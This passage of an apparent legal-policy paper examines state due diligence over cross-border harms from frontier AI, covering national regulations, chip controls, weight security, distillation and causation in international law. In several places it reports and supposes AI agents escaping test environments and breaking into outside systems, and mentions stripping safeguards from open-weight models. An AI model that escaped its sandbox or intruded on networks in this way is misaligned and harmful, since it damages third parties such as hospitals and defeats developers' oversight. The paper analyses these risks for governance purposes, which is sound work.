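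The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine is only four months old, so any record of its use is weaker evidence of diligence than the fact that the Commission has it.

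The Act has two weaknesses as a protection for people outside Europe. Developers must assess systemic risks "at Union level", so a French company is not clearly required to consider what its agent might do to a hospital in Peru. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether this exclusion would cover a test that was supposed to stay on a closed network but reached the internet by mistake. The developer could argue that it never meant to test in the real world, and the Commission could answer that the agent was acting there anyway.

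### China and the United Kingdom

China regulated public chatbots early. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China, with no computing or revenue threshold. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, these providers register before they launch, which makes the system closer to prior authorization than anything in American law.

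From a foreign government's point of view, the assessment mainly covers the wrong dangers. The accompanying national standard deals mostly with prohibited political content, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. A model that refuses forbidden questions could pass and still be able to break into a foreign power company's computer systems. The Measures also exclude organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover a company's internal hacking tests.

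A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Under separate rules in force since November 2025, operators of computer networks must report relatively serious cyber security incidents to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours, or one hour if the network is critical infrastructure. These deadlines are much shorter than California's. But the rules concern networks in China, and it is unclear whether an operator would have to report that its agent had attacked a network abroad. Officials can inspect providers, order corrections and suspend services, and they can impose fines under China's general laws on cyber security and data.

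China's most important text on frontier risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is voluntary. A national standards committee revised it in September 2025, and it discusses loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments through an industry alliance. Both documents show that Chinese authorities and developers know about these dangers, which makes the lack of binding rules harder to explain.

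The United Kingdom has no statute written for frontier models. Existing regulators apply general laws in their own fields, and the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. The institute has unusual expertise, but developers can legally decline to cooperate. This matters less than it would in the United States, because Britain is the home state of few frontier developers. However, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the British government still has a duty over work done there even though the parent company is American.

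### The five acts compared

The steps in the prevention articles can be reduced to five: authorize, assess, monitor, enforce and warn. The table includes New York and Illinois rules that have not yet taken effect.

| | Authorize | Assess | Monitor | Enforce | Warn other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | No | By the developer | Regular risk summaries and incident reports | Penalties | No duty |
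| **New York** | Filing only | By the developer | As in California, but faster reports | Higher penalties | No duty, but officials may share reports |
| **Illinois** | Filing only | By the developer | As in New York, with yearly audits | Higher penalties | No duty |
| **US federal government** | No | Voluntary | Voluntary | No frontier AI law to enforce | No general duty |
| **European Union** | Notification only | By the developer, and the Commission can test too | Incident reports and demands for information | Large fines, restriction or withdrawal | National authorities in the EU "as appropriate" |
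| **China** | Registration of many public services | Mainly of content | Inspections and rapid network reports | Fines, corrections and suspension | No duty |
| **United Kingdom** | No | Voluntary | Voluntary | No frontier AI law to enforce | No duty |

The rules are weakest in the last column. In California and Illinois, officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Neither state's act mentions foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That phrase might include a foreign government such as Peru's, but the act does not require anyone to inform it.

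The American 24-hour rule requires the developer to notify an "appropriate" authority with jurisdiction, but the acts do not require that authority to be American. If an AI agent endangered patients in Lima, the Peruvian police might be the sensible authority to notify. However, the company could probably comply by notifying the FBI instead, and the duty applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

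European law comes closest to an international warning system, because a report may reach national authorities in several countries. The AI Act permits but does not require the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. The US-China hotline could eventually help those two countries, but neither has announced a domestic law that would require companies to supply information for it.

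Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, argues that such different national systems make it harder for governments and companies to follow shared rules on responsibility when harm crosses a border. The missing warnings are an example. If an American AI agent caused a death in a Peruvian hospital, the developer would have to tell California, though it might do so only after 15 days, but California would not have to tell the US government, and the US government would not have to tell Peru.

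### Whether voluntary promises are enough

The United States could defend its federal policy by pointing out that due diligence is an obligation of conduct, which usually leaves a state some choice of means. The International Law Commission's prevention articles refer to "legislative, administrative or other action", and an agreement with companies might count as other action. Such agreements also have practical advantages. The White House obtained the accord within weeks of the summer's disclosures, whereas Congress has spent much longer discussing bills. Companies can update their controls as models change, and their engineers often understand the dangers better than legislators do. An accident does not prove that voluntary controls are inadequate, since airlines still have crashes under strict binding rules.

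Voluntary promises can also become legally binding. SB 53 allows penalties against a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote the accord's controls into its framework, California's attorney general could enforce them. This would give the United States a better defence than the accord alone, though the framework need only address catastrophic risks and the company can later revise it.

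By the time of the accord, the government knew that Anthropic had reported four break-ins by Claude models during tests, and that Meta had joined OpenAI in disclosing testing incidents. All this happened after major developers had published safety policies and many had made the Seoul commitments in 2024. Having seen those promises fail, the government needed a reason to think that a similar promise would work better.

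California's legislature found in SB 53 that voluntary reporting by developers was not "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, and that the state needed mandatory reports. New York's legislature made almost the same finding. An affected state could quote both legislatures to show that American authorities knew of this weakness before the accord. The findings concerned transparency, but their reasoning readily applies to test environments.

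The strongest legal comparison is with deep-seabed mining, where a sponsoring state cannot meet its duty through a private agreement with the miner. The United States could reply that it does not sponsor AI companies and that the accord, unlike such an agreement, is public. It would still have to explain how it expected to find out if a company broke its commitments. Under the accord, reports go to the company's own board, not to the government, and no federal law would stop a company from dismissing an auditor whose findings it disliked.

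A court would probably give the accord some weight as a first response in September 2026, especially if federal officials followed it with inspections or binding rules. The accord would deserve less weight with each month they did neither, and very little after another similar break-in. Isolating a dangerous test from the internet is cheap, and an inspector can check it, so the usual argument that regulation holds back innovation is weak here.

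The accord offers even less on warnings, because neither its four layers of control nor its promise of industry standards includes a duty to tell an affected government about an intrusion. The president could correct much of this without Congress by ordering federal agencies to share what they learn about an intrusion by an American AI agent with the government whose systems it entered. That order would not force companies to report intrusions.

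## What a state can and cannot physically control

A home state can enforce its AI laws only against people and machines within its reach. That was enough in many of the cases that shaped the duty of due diligence, because the source of the danger stayed in one place. Canada could send inspectors to the smelter at Trail, and Albania could watch the strait where someone had laid mines. But a trained AI model is a computer file, and once a copy has left the country, the home state may be unable to get it back, switch it off or even find out who has it.

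### Uranium and a computer file

Proposals for governing AI often borrow from nuclear energy. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), for example, starts from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech and argues that the United States and its allies can use their lead in AI in a similar way.

Bomb material is hard to make and easy to measure, which helps nuclear inspectors. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and raising that share usually takes thousands of centrifuges. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors weigh the stored material, which would be lighter after a theft, and compare the result with the operator's records. They also seal containers and wipe surfaces to collect particles that would reveal secret enrichment.

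A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Copying the model leaves the original unchanged, so the owner cannot discover the theft by checking whether anything is missing. The server may log the transfer, but a skilled intruder can disguise it as ordinary traffic or alter the log. The copy works as well as the original and emits nothing that a foreign inspector could measure.

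Like uranium, the chips that train and run a model are scarce, expensive and physical. A state's control therefore declines over the model's life.

| Stage | What the state can see | What it can stop | Can it reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and shipments that exporters declare | Exports by companies that obey its law | Rarely, once smugglers have moved the chips abroad |
| Data centre | The building, its power use and, if the law requires it, its customers | Construction, electricity and rentals | Yes, by closing it |
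| Training run | Its size, if the developer or cloud provider reports it | The run, while it lasts | Partly, because staff remember what they learned |
| Stored weights | The developer's security, by inspection | Careless storage and open transfers | Only until someone takes a copy |
| Access through the company's servers | Accounts and traffic, from the company's records | Use by one customer or by everyone | Mostly, but customers keep the answers |
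| Published weights | Downloads from public sites | The first publication, and hosting at home | No |

### Chips and the data centres that hold them

The United States has tried hardest to control the first stage. In October 2022, its Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and has changed the rules several times since. The rules now depend on the buyer as well as the destination. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to supply a subsidiary of a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, even if the subsidiary operates elsewhere.

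*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power for AI. The paper combines an estimate based on indictments and press reports about chips leaving the legal supply chain with another based on reporting on the grey market inside China. The publicly alleged cases alone came to almost 300,000. The combined estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

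Trade data are consistent with large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In the largest criminal case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain that reached "our customers' customers' customer" and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

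Smuggling shows that AI chips are hard to count, even though they are the easiest part of AI to count. The highest plausible estimate of the number smuggled is more than five times the lowest, a range that would be unacceptable for enriched uranium. Smuggling alone does not prove that the United States was careless.

Some of the gaps are also deliberate. In January 2026, the Commerce Department set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. One condition is that a product's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reports that an interagency committee approved trade restrictions on DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held them back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. There may be good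 diplomatic reasons for such decisions, but a government that makes them cannot later claim it was unable to act.

Data centres are easier to find than chips. Epoch estimated, for example, that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. But finding a data centre does not establish who is using its chips, and Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips began to rent them abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave China's Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman complaining of similar arrangements in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

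On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will give companies from China or the other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100 chips, far fewer than in Tencent's deal. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts serving such customers on that scale.

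A court may not uphold all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over such rentals. The department now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

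Even full enforcement would slow developers more than stop them. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, usually leaves six months between major releases. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

### From the training run to the stored file

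Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a government that knows about a training run has time to stop it. But officials cannot tell from an electricity meter whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. They depend on the developer or its cloud provider to tell them, which is why the European Union's notification rule matters. Restricting access to chips is less effective once training ends, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it.

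From then on, the state's control depends on how well the developer guards the file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes how a thief might steal such a file. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct methods of attack and defines five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic attackers, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 their top-priority operations.

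Developers' public commitments have tended to fall short of level 5, the top level. When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy covered criminal groups and corporate spies but not states that specifically targeted the company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for level 5, appeared in draft only in May 2026, so the industry was still working out what that level requires. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that some laboratories still keep weights on researchers' own laptops, though this is becoming less common.

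No confirmed theft of a leading model's weights seems to have become public. That is only mildly reassuring, because a thief can copy weights without removing the original, so a theft could go unnoticed. Stolen weights would be hard to contain, as a 2023 leak shows. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies.

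Theft matters for due diligence because a state can require security and inspect it. Suppose a model could help with mass-casualty weapons, and American officials let the company secure it only against amateurs. If a criminal gang then stole the model, a foreign victim would have good evidence of carelessness. The evidence would be much weaker if a foreign intelligence service had broken through level 4 defences.

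The state has even less control over what the developer's staff know. According to a later RAND report, a company can keep weights in one secure place, but the techniques behind them are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An engineer who takes a job abroad can bring much of that knowledge along without stealing anything.

### The American control on weights

The United States briefly tried to regulate model weights themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes as the first export control on model weights. According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), the rule covered only certain closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private.

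The *AI Diffusion Rule*, from the department's export control bureau (BIS), also dealt with foreign companies that trained such a model on rented American machines. It told cloud providers to treat certain foreign customers' requests for help with such training as a warning sign.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with other countries. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the earlier one.

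Withdrawing the control removed a novel but modest safeguard. The control could have made an honest company seek a licence before sending weights to a data centre abroad, but it would not have stopped theft, and it did not apply to companies that published their weights. An affected state could still cite the episode as evidence that American officials knew weights could be dangerous abroad and believed they had the power to regulate them.

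### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can obtain some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half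 its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

American security agencies broadened the accusation on 8 September 2026 to include Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports.

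Anthropic competes with these companies and the US government has its own dispute with China, so neither is impartial. But Reuters found wide use of distillation in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Its report, Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), adds that distillation is not illegal in itself and cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. It may also fail to reproduce the safeguards. Anthropic warns that a model trained this way is unlikely to refuse dangerous requests as the original would.

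The home state has strong control over some parts of this stage and weak control over others. The developer can close an account in seconds, and the government can order it to check customers' identities, but neither can take back answers the model has already given. A large business may also send as many questions as someone copying the model, so high traffic alone is weak evidence of copying. If the developer had banned Chinese customers and its rivals used fraud to gain access, the United States could reasonably say that it had required enough of the developer.

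The copied model then has its own home state. If Moonshot's model harmed a hospital in Peru, China would owe the duty to supervise Moonshot. The American agencies described Beijing as tacitly encouraging distillation without directing it. Even if they are right, encouragement alone would not make the copying an act of the Chinese state under Article 8.

### Published weights and straying agents

Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights for anyone to download. DeepSeek did this with R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI did it that August with two models, the smaller of which runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

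Governments can act against a company's service but not against copies of its model that people have already downloaded. Days after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data protection authority acted against the company's chatbot over its handling of personal data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could still run R1 at home. If researchers discovered that an open-weight model could help someone make a weapon, its developer could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to switch to it. A user with modest skills can also often remove the old version's refusals with further training.

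An agent that goes beyond its task is easier to stop when it runs on machines the developer controls. This is normally so in a case like the Hugging Face breach, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* describes. The developer can shut the model down, although it cannot undo the intrusion. The home state has no such way to stop a user's agent running on downloaded weights.

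### Carrying out the duty through cloud providers

A state can control computers better than files, so some researchers want it to regulate the companies that own the computers. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies check who their largest AI customers are, much as banks do. Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggested that these companies could also secure models, keep records, verify what customers report and help enforce the rules.

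Julian Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) connects this idea to international law. It covers "grey-zone" operations, such as influence campaigns and intrusions that put pressure on another state without amounting to a use of force. Domestic liability usually comes after the harm, and much of international law applies only to graver acts attributable to a state. Luo proposes that a state act earlier, placing duties on cloud providers to meet its own duty of due diligence.

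The provider would identify customers, preserve records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and, in some cases, suspend access. How much the state should require of the provider would depend on largely the same factors as due diligence itself, as well as on the provider's control over the infrastructure and leverage over the customer.

Luo's proposal offers a practical answer to the question of what the home state should have done. It applies only where the state already has a due diligence obligation, so it cannot help an affected state that has failed to show that the harm-prevention rule covers software. Luo does not claim that cloud companies owe duties under international law.

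If a criminal rented a thousand chips in Virginia to attack Peruvian hospitals with AI agents, the provider under Luo's scheme would know the customer's name, have records of the traffic, and be able to cut off access when Peru complained. American officials could no longer claim not to know who was responsible.

The scheme has gaps. Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so no independent provider monitors them and the state would have to inspect them directly. A criminal running a downloaded model on a few machines in a basement is not a cloud customer. Anthropic's account of the resellers also shows how easily a determined customer can hide behind thousands of false names.

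A provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses without seeing what it is for. Closer monitoring would require looking into private data. Heim and colleagues call the balance between confidentiality and reducing risk a critical challenge, and they think international participation is essential. Otherwise, a customer turned away by an American provider could rent from a foreign one that monitors less closely.

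The November 2026 chip rule already uses some of these tools. Exporters are expected to keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, and they are presumed to know of a violation if the data centre cannot supply enough information. But the rule screens for Chinese ownership rather than dangerous activity, so a customer from a friendly country who planned to attack hospitals would pass.

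### Why the duty moves to the earlier stages

A state's duty depends on its capacity to influence events, so no court would expect the United States to recall a publicly released model from a million private computers. But an affected state could argue that the United States should have acted earlier, when officials could still have prevented the release and knew that they could not reverse it. ITLOS treated irreversible harm as a reason for stricter care, and the same reasoning applies to an irreversible loss of control.

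Suppose two companies each develop an agent with the same hacking skills. One company keeps the weights and sells access through its servers. Its home state might reasonably allow the sale after basic tests, provided the company watches for misuse and can withdraw the agent. The other company plans to publish the weights. Its home state should want to know what the agent can do without its safeguards, because the company cannot withdraw the weights once they are published. The state could also require the company to offer the agent through its own servers for some months first, so that serious problems appear while the company can still fix them.

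Many developers and researchers would object to this. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) mentions an open letter that summer on the importance of open-weight models. Such models let outsiders study how AI works, let a hospital analyse records without sending them to a foreign company, and give countries without a frontier developer something to build on. A rule that treated every publication as dangerous would lose those benefits for little gain in safety. But the diligence required rises with the risk, so a small translation model would need hardly any scrutiny. The difficult cases are the most capable models, for which tests before publication may miss a danger that users discover a year later. A state that required good tests and acted sensibly on the results would not be responsible merely because the tests missed something.

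Some duties continue after the home state loses control of a model. The state can warn other governments about what the model can do, order websites on its territory to stop hosting it, and prosecute people there who misuse it. These measures can reduce the damage, but they are no substitute for what the state could have required before it lost control.

Under its chip controls, the United States claims the power to make a data centre in Malaysia identify its customers. This makes it harder for the United States to plead that it lacked the means to make a company in California secure its model weights.

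## When a capability has spread: causation and the limits of responsibility

A home state that acts before a developer releases a dangerous model often gains only months. Other companies match the model, some of them publish their weights, and the price of using the capability falls sharply. An affected state that wants compensation then has to show that the home state's carelessness caused its injury, and that the attackers could not have used another model instead.

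### How fast capabilities spread

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on its index of general capability by an average of four months since January. This gap was about as large as the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The lag in hacking skills seems somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it in July at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it in October at six to seven months.

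These figures may be a little low. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was still significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had observed in two closed models, and warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

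Prices fall even faster than the lag suggests. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate starts at 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

Suppose a developer releases a model that can turn software flaws into working attacks for $1,000 each. This price is realistic, since Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. The table assumes that the price falls at a constant rate, as fast as the price of reaching a given benchmark score, and that an attacker pays the market price and needs nothing else expensive.

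| Time since release | Price if it falls 5-fold a year | Price if it falls 13-fold a year | Uses that $10,000 buys at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | $1,000 | $1,000 | 10 |
| 6 months | $447 | $277 | 36 |
| 1 year | $200 | $77 | 130 |
| 2 years | $40 | $6 | 1,690 |

If the price instead fell at Roodman and Bye's high early rate at first, and the decline slowed steadily to their later rate, each use would cost about $27 after one year and $3 after two.

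These rates come from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. A real attack also involves failed attempts and human work, which may not get cheaper as quickly. But the little evidence on hacking also suggests that costs are falling fast. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents.

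### Breach without compensation

An affected state can establish a breach without proving that proper care would have prevented its injury. The International Court of Justice said in its climate opinion that a state is responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes harm. Causation matters when the injured state asks for reparation, because reparation presupposes damage.

Without that proof, the affected state can still ask a court to declare the breach, order the other government to end it if it is continuing, and in some cases require assurances that it will not happen again. The careless government must also still perform its original duty. If the United States had no rule on isolating dangerous tests, Peru could therefore seek a judgment that the United States must adopt adequate controls, even if Peru could not show that such a rule would have saved a particular hospital.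 Bosnia was in a similar position after Srebrenica. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database* recounts that the Court found a breach but no causal link to the losses.

Compensation requires what the Court calls "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. The link must be certain enough to show that the breach made a difference and direct enough that the injury is not a remote consequence.

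The Court applied this test in 2018, when it decided what Nicaragua owed for digging channels on Costa Rican land. Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million and received $378,890.59. The Court accepted that an injured state can sometimes receive compensation for environmental damage even when it cannot prove the exact extent of that damage.

In its *Judgment of 9 February 2022*, on the reparations Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its invasion and occupation of Congolese territory, the Court said the causal link required can vary with the rule broken and the nature of the injury. Uganda had occupied Ituri, a district in eastern Congo, and had failed in its duty to stop other armed groups from abusing people there. The Court therefore left it to Uganda to prove that a particular injury there had not resulted from this failure. It awarded Congo $325 million, according to the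 Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment*, although Congo had claimed more than $11 billion.

In a dispute over AI, an affected state would want to shift the burden of proof in the same way, since the home state can obtain the developer's records and a foreign hospital cannot. The argument is reasonable while the model stays on the developer's servers in the home state. It is weak once strangers in other countries run copies, because the Court relied on Uganda's position as an occupying power, and a home state has no comparable authority over a computer abroad.

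### Many contributors

Climate change raises a similar problem, because nearly every state has contributed to the damage. The International Court of Justice held that a state does not escape reparation merely because its breach was one of several causes, but that the injured state must prove the causal link in each case. The Court thus rejected both the argument of some governments that having so many contributors made causation impossible to establish and the request of others that it presume causation.

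The Court divided proof of causation into two steps. Scientists can often show whether climate change caused a flood or drought. The injured state must then show how much of the damage is due to a particular state. In a dispute over AI, the corresponding steps would be to show that a model made an attack possible and that the home state's carelessness made the model available to the attacker.

Both steps are harder for AI. A hospital's records may show how an intruder got in but not which model wrote the code. The Court also noted that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to greenhouse gas emissions. Nobody can calculate a country's share of the world's hacking capability, and the figure would mean little anyway. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, whereas an attack may have relied on only one model.

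The Court may award a lump sum in exceptional cases when the extent of the damage is uncertain. Peru could use this rule if it could not put an exact price on two weeks of cancelled operations, but it would still have to prove that the United States had contributed to the attack.

### The developer's own agent

Suppose an American company builds an agent with strong hacking skills, American officials carelessly require no tests or safeguards, and a hospital in Peru suffers $30 million in damage. Suppose also that a court has accepted that due diligence covers this kind of harm.

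Peru's claim is strongest if the agent leaves the company's own test environment and disables the hospital. An inspection would probably have exposed the open internet connection, and without that connection the agent could not have reached Peru. The United States could reply that an inspector might have missed the connection, or that the company might have ignored the rule. Peru would need some evidence against this, such as the company's record of obeying similar rules elsewhere, but a court would not expect Peru to remove every doubt.

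The agent's autonomy is a weak defense for the United States, because no other person made a free decision between the failure to regulate and the injury. Such an escape was also foreseeable after the disclosures of summer 2026.

### A criminal with a published model

The claim is harder to establish if the company publishes the model's weights and, eight months later, a gang in another country removes the safeguards and uses the model to lock the hospital's records for ransom. The United States would argue that the gang's choice to commit a crime broke the chain of causation.

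Under international law, a state that fails to prevent harm may have to pay for all of it, even if someone else also caused it. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to pay Britain £843,947, the full amount of its claim, although nobody had proved that Albania laid the mines. The International Law Commission's commentary on reparation cites the case as an example of a state paying in full for damage with more than one cause. This makes sense because a duty to protect others against wrongdoers would be worth little if the wrongdoer's act always excused the state's failure to protect them.

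But a warning from Albania would very probably have kept the British ships out of the minefield. Peru would have to prove a longer series of facts:

- that the gang used this model
- that proper tests would have revealed its hacking skills
- that a careful government would then have prevented publication or required an effective safeguard
- that the gang could not have carried out the attack by other means

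If, for illustration, each of the four points is 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. Peru might therefore have strong evidence on every point and still fail to establish a sufficiently certain link.

The last point depends heavily on when the attack happened. If the gang attacked a month after publication, it may have had no other model that was good enough. Other developers' models lag by four to seven months in hacking skills, so after eight months the gang could probably have downloaded a comparable one. The same careless decision could therefore make the United States liable for an early attack but not a later one.

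An intermediary may also be careless but not criminal. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The local company is the more obvious defendant, while the original developer's liability is unsettled. The developer's home state is even further removed from the harm, and the affected state would have to show that the fault lay in the original model and not in what the local company did with it.

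### A rival model two years later

Now suppose that a company in another country builds an equally capable model two years later, without using the American company's weights, answers or confidential methods, and that an agent running on this model disables the hospital. The United States may still have breached its duty two years earlier, but it almost certainly owes Peru no compensation for this attack, because better American rules would not have stopped the other company.

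Peru could argue that the American company encouraged others to build such an agent by showing that it was possible. A court would probably find this link too remote, because Peru's argument would make every inventor's home state responsible for every later product that used the same idea. Peru should instead complain to the rival's home state, which could have supervised the rival.

The answer could change if the rival had stolen the American model's weights or used the model's answers to copy its abilities. Peru could then argue that the rival got the capability because of poor American security. But even that causal link weakens with time. At Roodman and Bye's average rate of decline, an attack that cost $1,000 when the American model came out would cost about $6 by then, and the attacker could probably choose among many models.

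### Whether others would have built it anyway

The argument that someone else would soon have released an equally dangerous model does not excuse carelessness, but it can defeat a claim for compensation if the carelessness made no difference to the harm.

The argument that someone else would have built a comparable model is often too general. Even if someone would have done so by December, a gang might not have been able to use one in June. A court should ask what was available to the attackers on the date of the attack.

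A delay can also prevent harm permanently. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for network defenders to prepare. If careful regulation had kept a model from criminals for six months, the hospital might have repaired the flaw that the gang later exploited. Peru would still need evidence that the hospital would have used the time, such as a record of installing security updates promptly. If the hospital had left the flaw open for three years, the delay would probably have only postponed the attack.

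The argument is most troublesome when two governments are careless at once. Suppose an American company and a Chinese company publish equally dangerous models in the same week, and a gang downloads both but uses only the American one. If the United States could avoid paying because the Chinese model would have worked just as well, one government's carelessness would excuse the other's. The Court's rule on several causes only partly helps Peru, because the Chinese model was available but contributed nothing to the attack. A court could reasonably hold the United States responsible for the attack and refuse to reduce its liability on the ground that China was equally careless, but no international court has decided such a case about AI.

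### When several states are responsible

Article 47 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility applies when several states are responsible for the *same* wrongful act. The injured state may claim against any of them but cannot recover more than its loss. A state that pays may seek a contribution from the others. In 1992, for example, the International Court of Justice allowed Nauru to sue Australia alone over damage from phosphate mining, although Australia had administered the island with Britain and New Zealand. Australia later settled for 107 million Australian dollars.

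Article 47 would apply to AI if, for example, two governments ran a joint testing office that carelessly approved a dangerous agent. It fits the criminal case less well, because the American failure to regulate the developer and any failure by the gang's host state to stop the attack would be separate wrongful acts.

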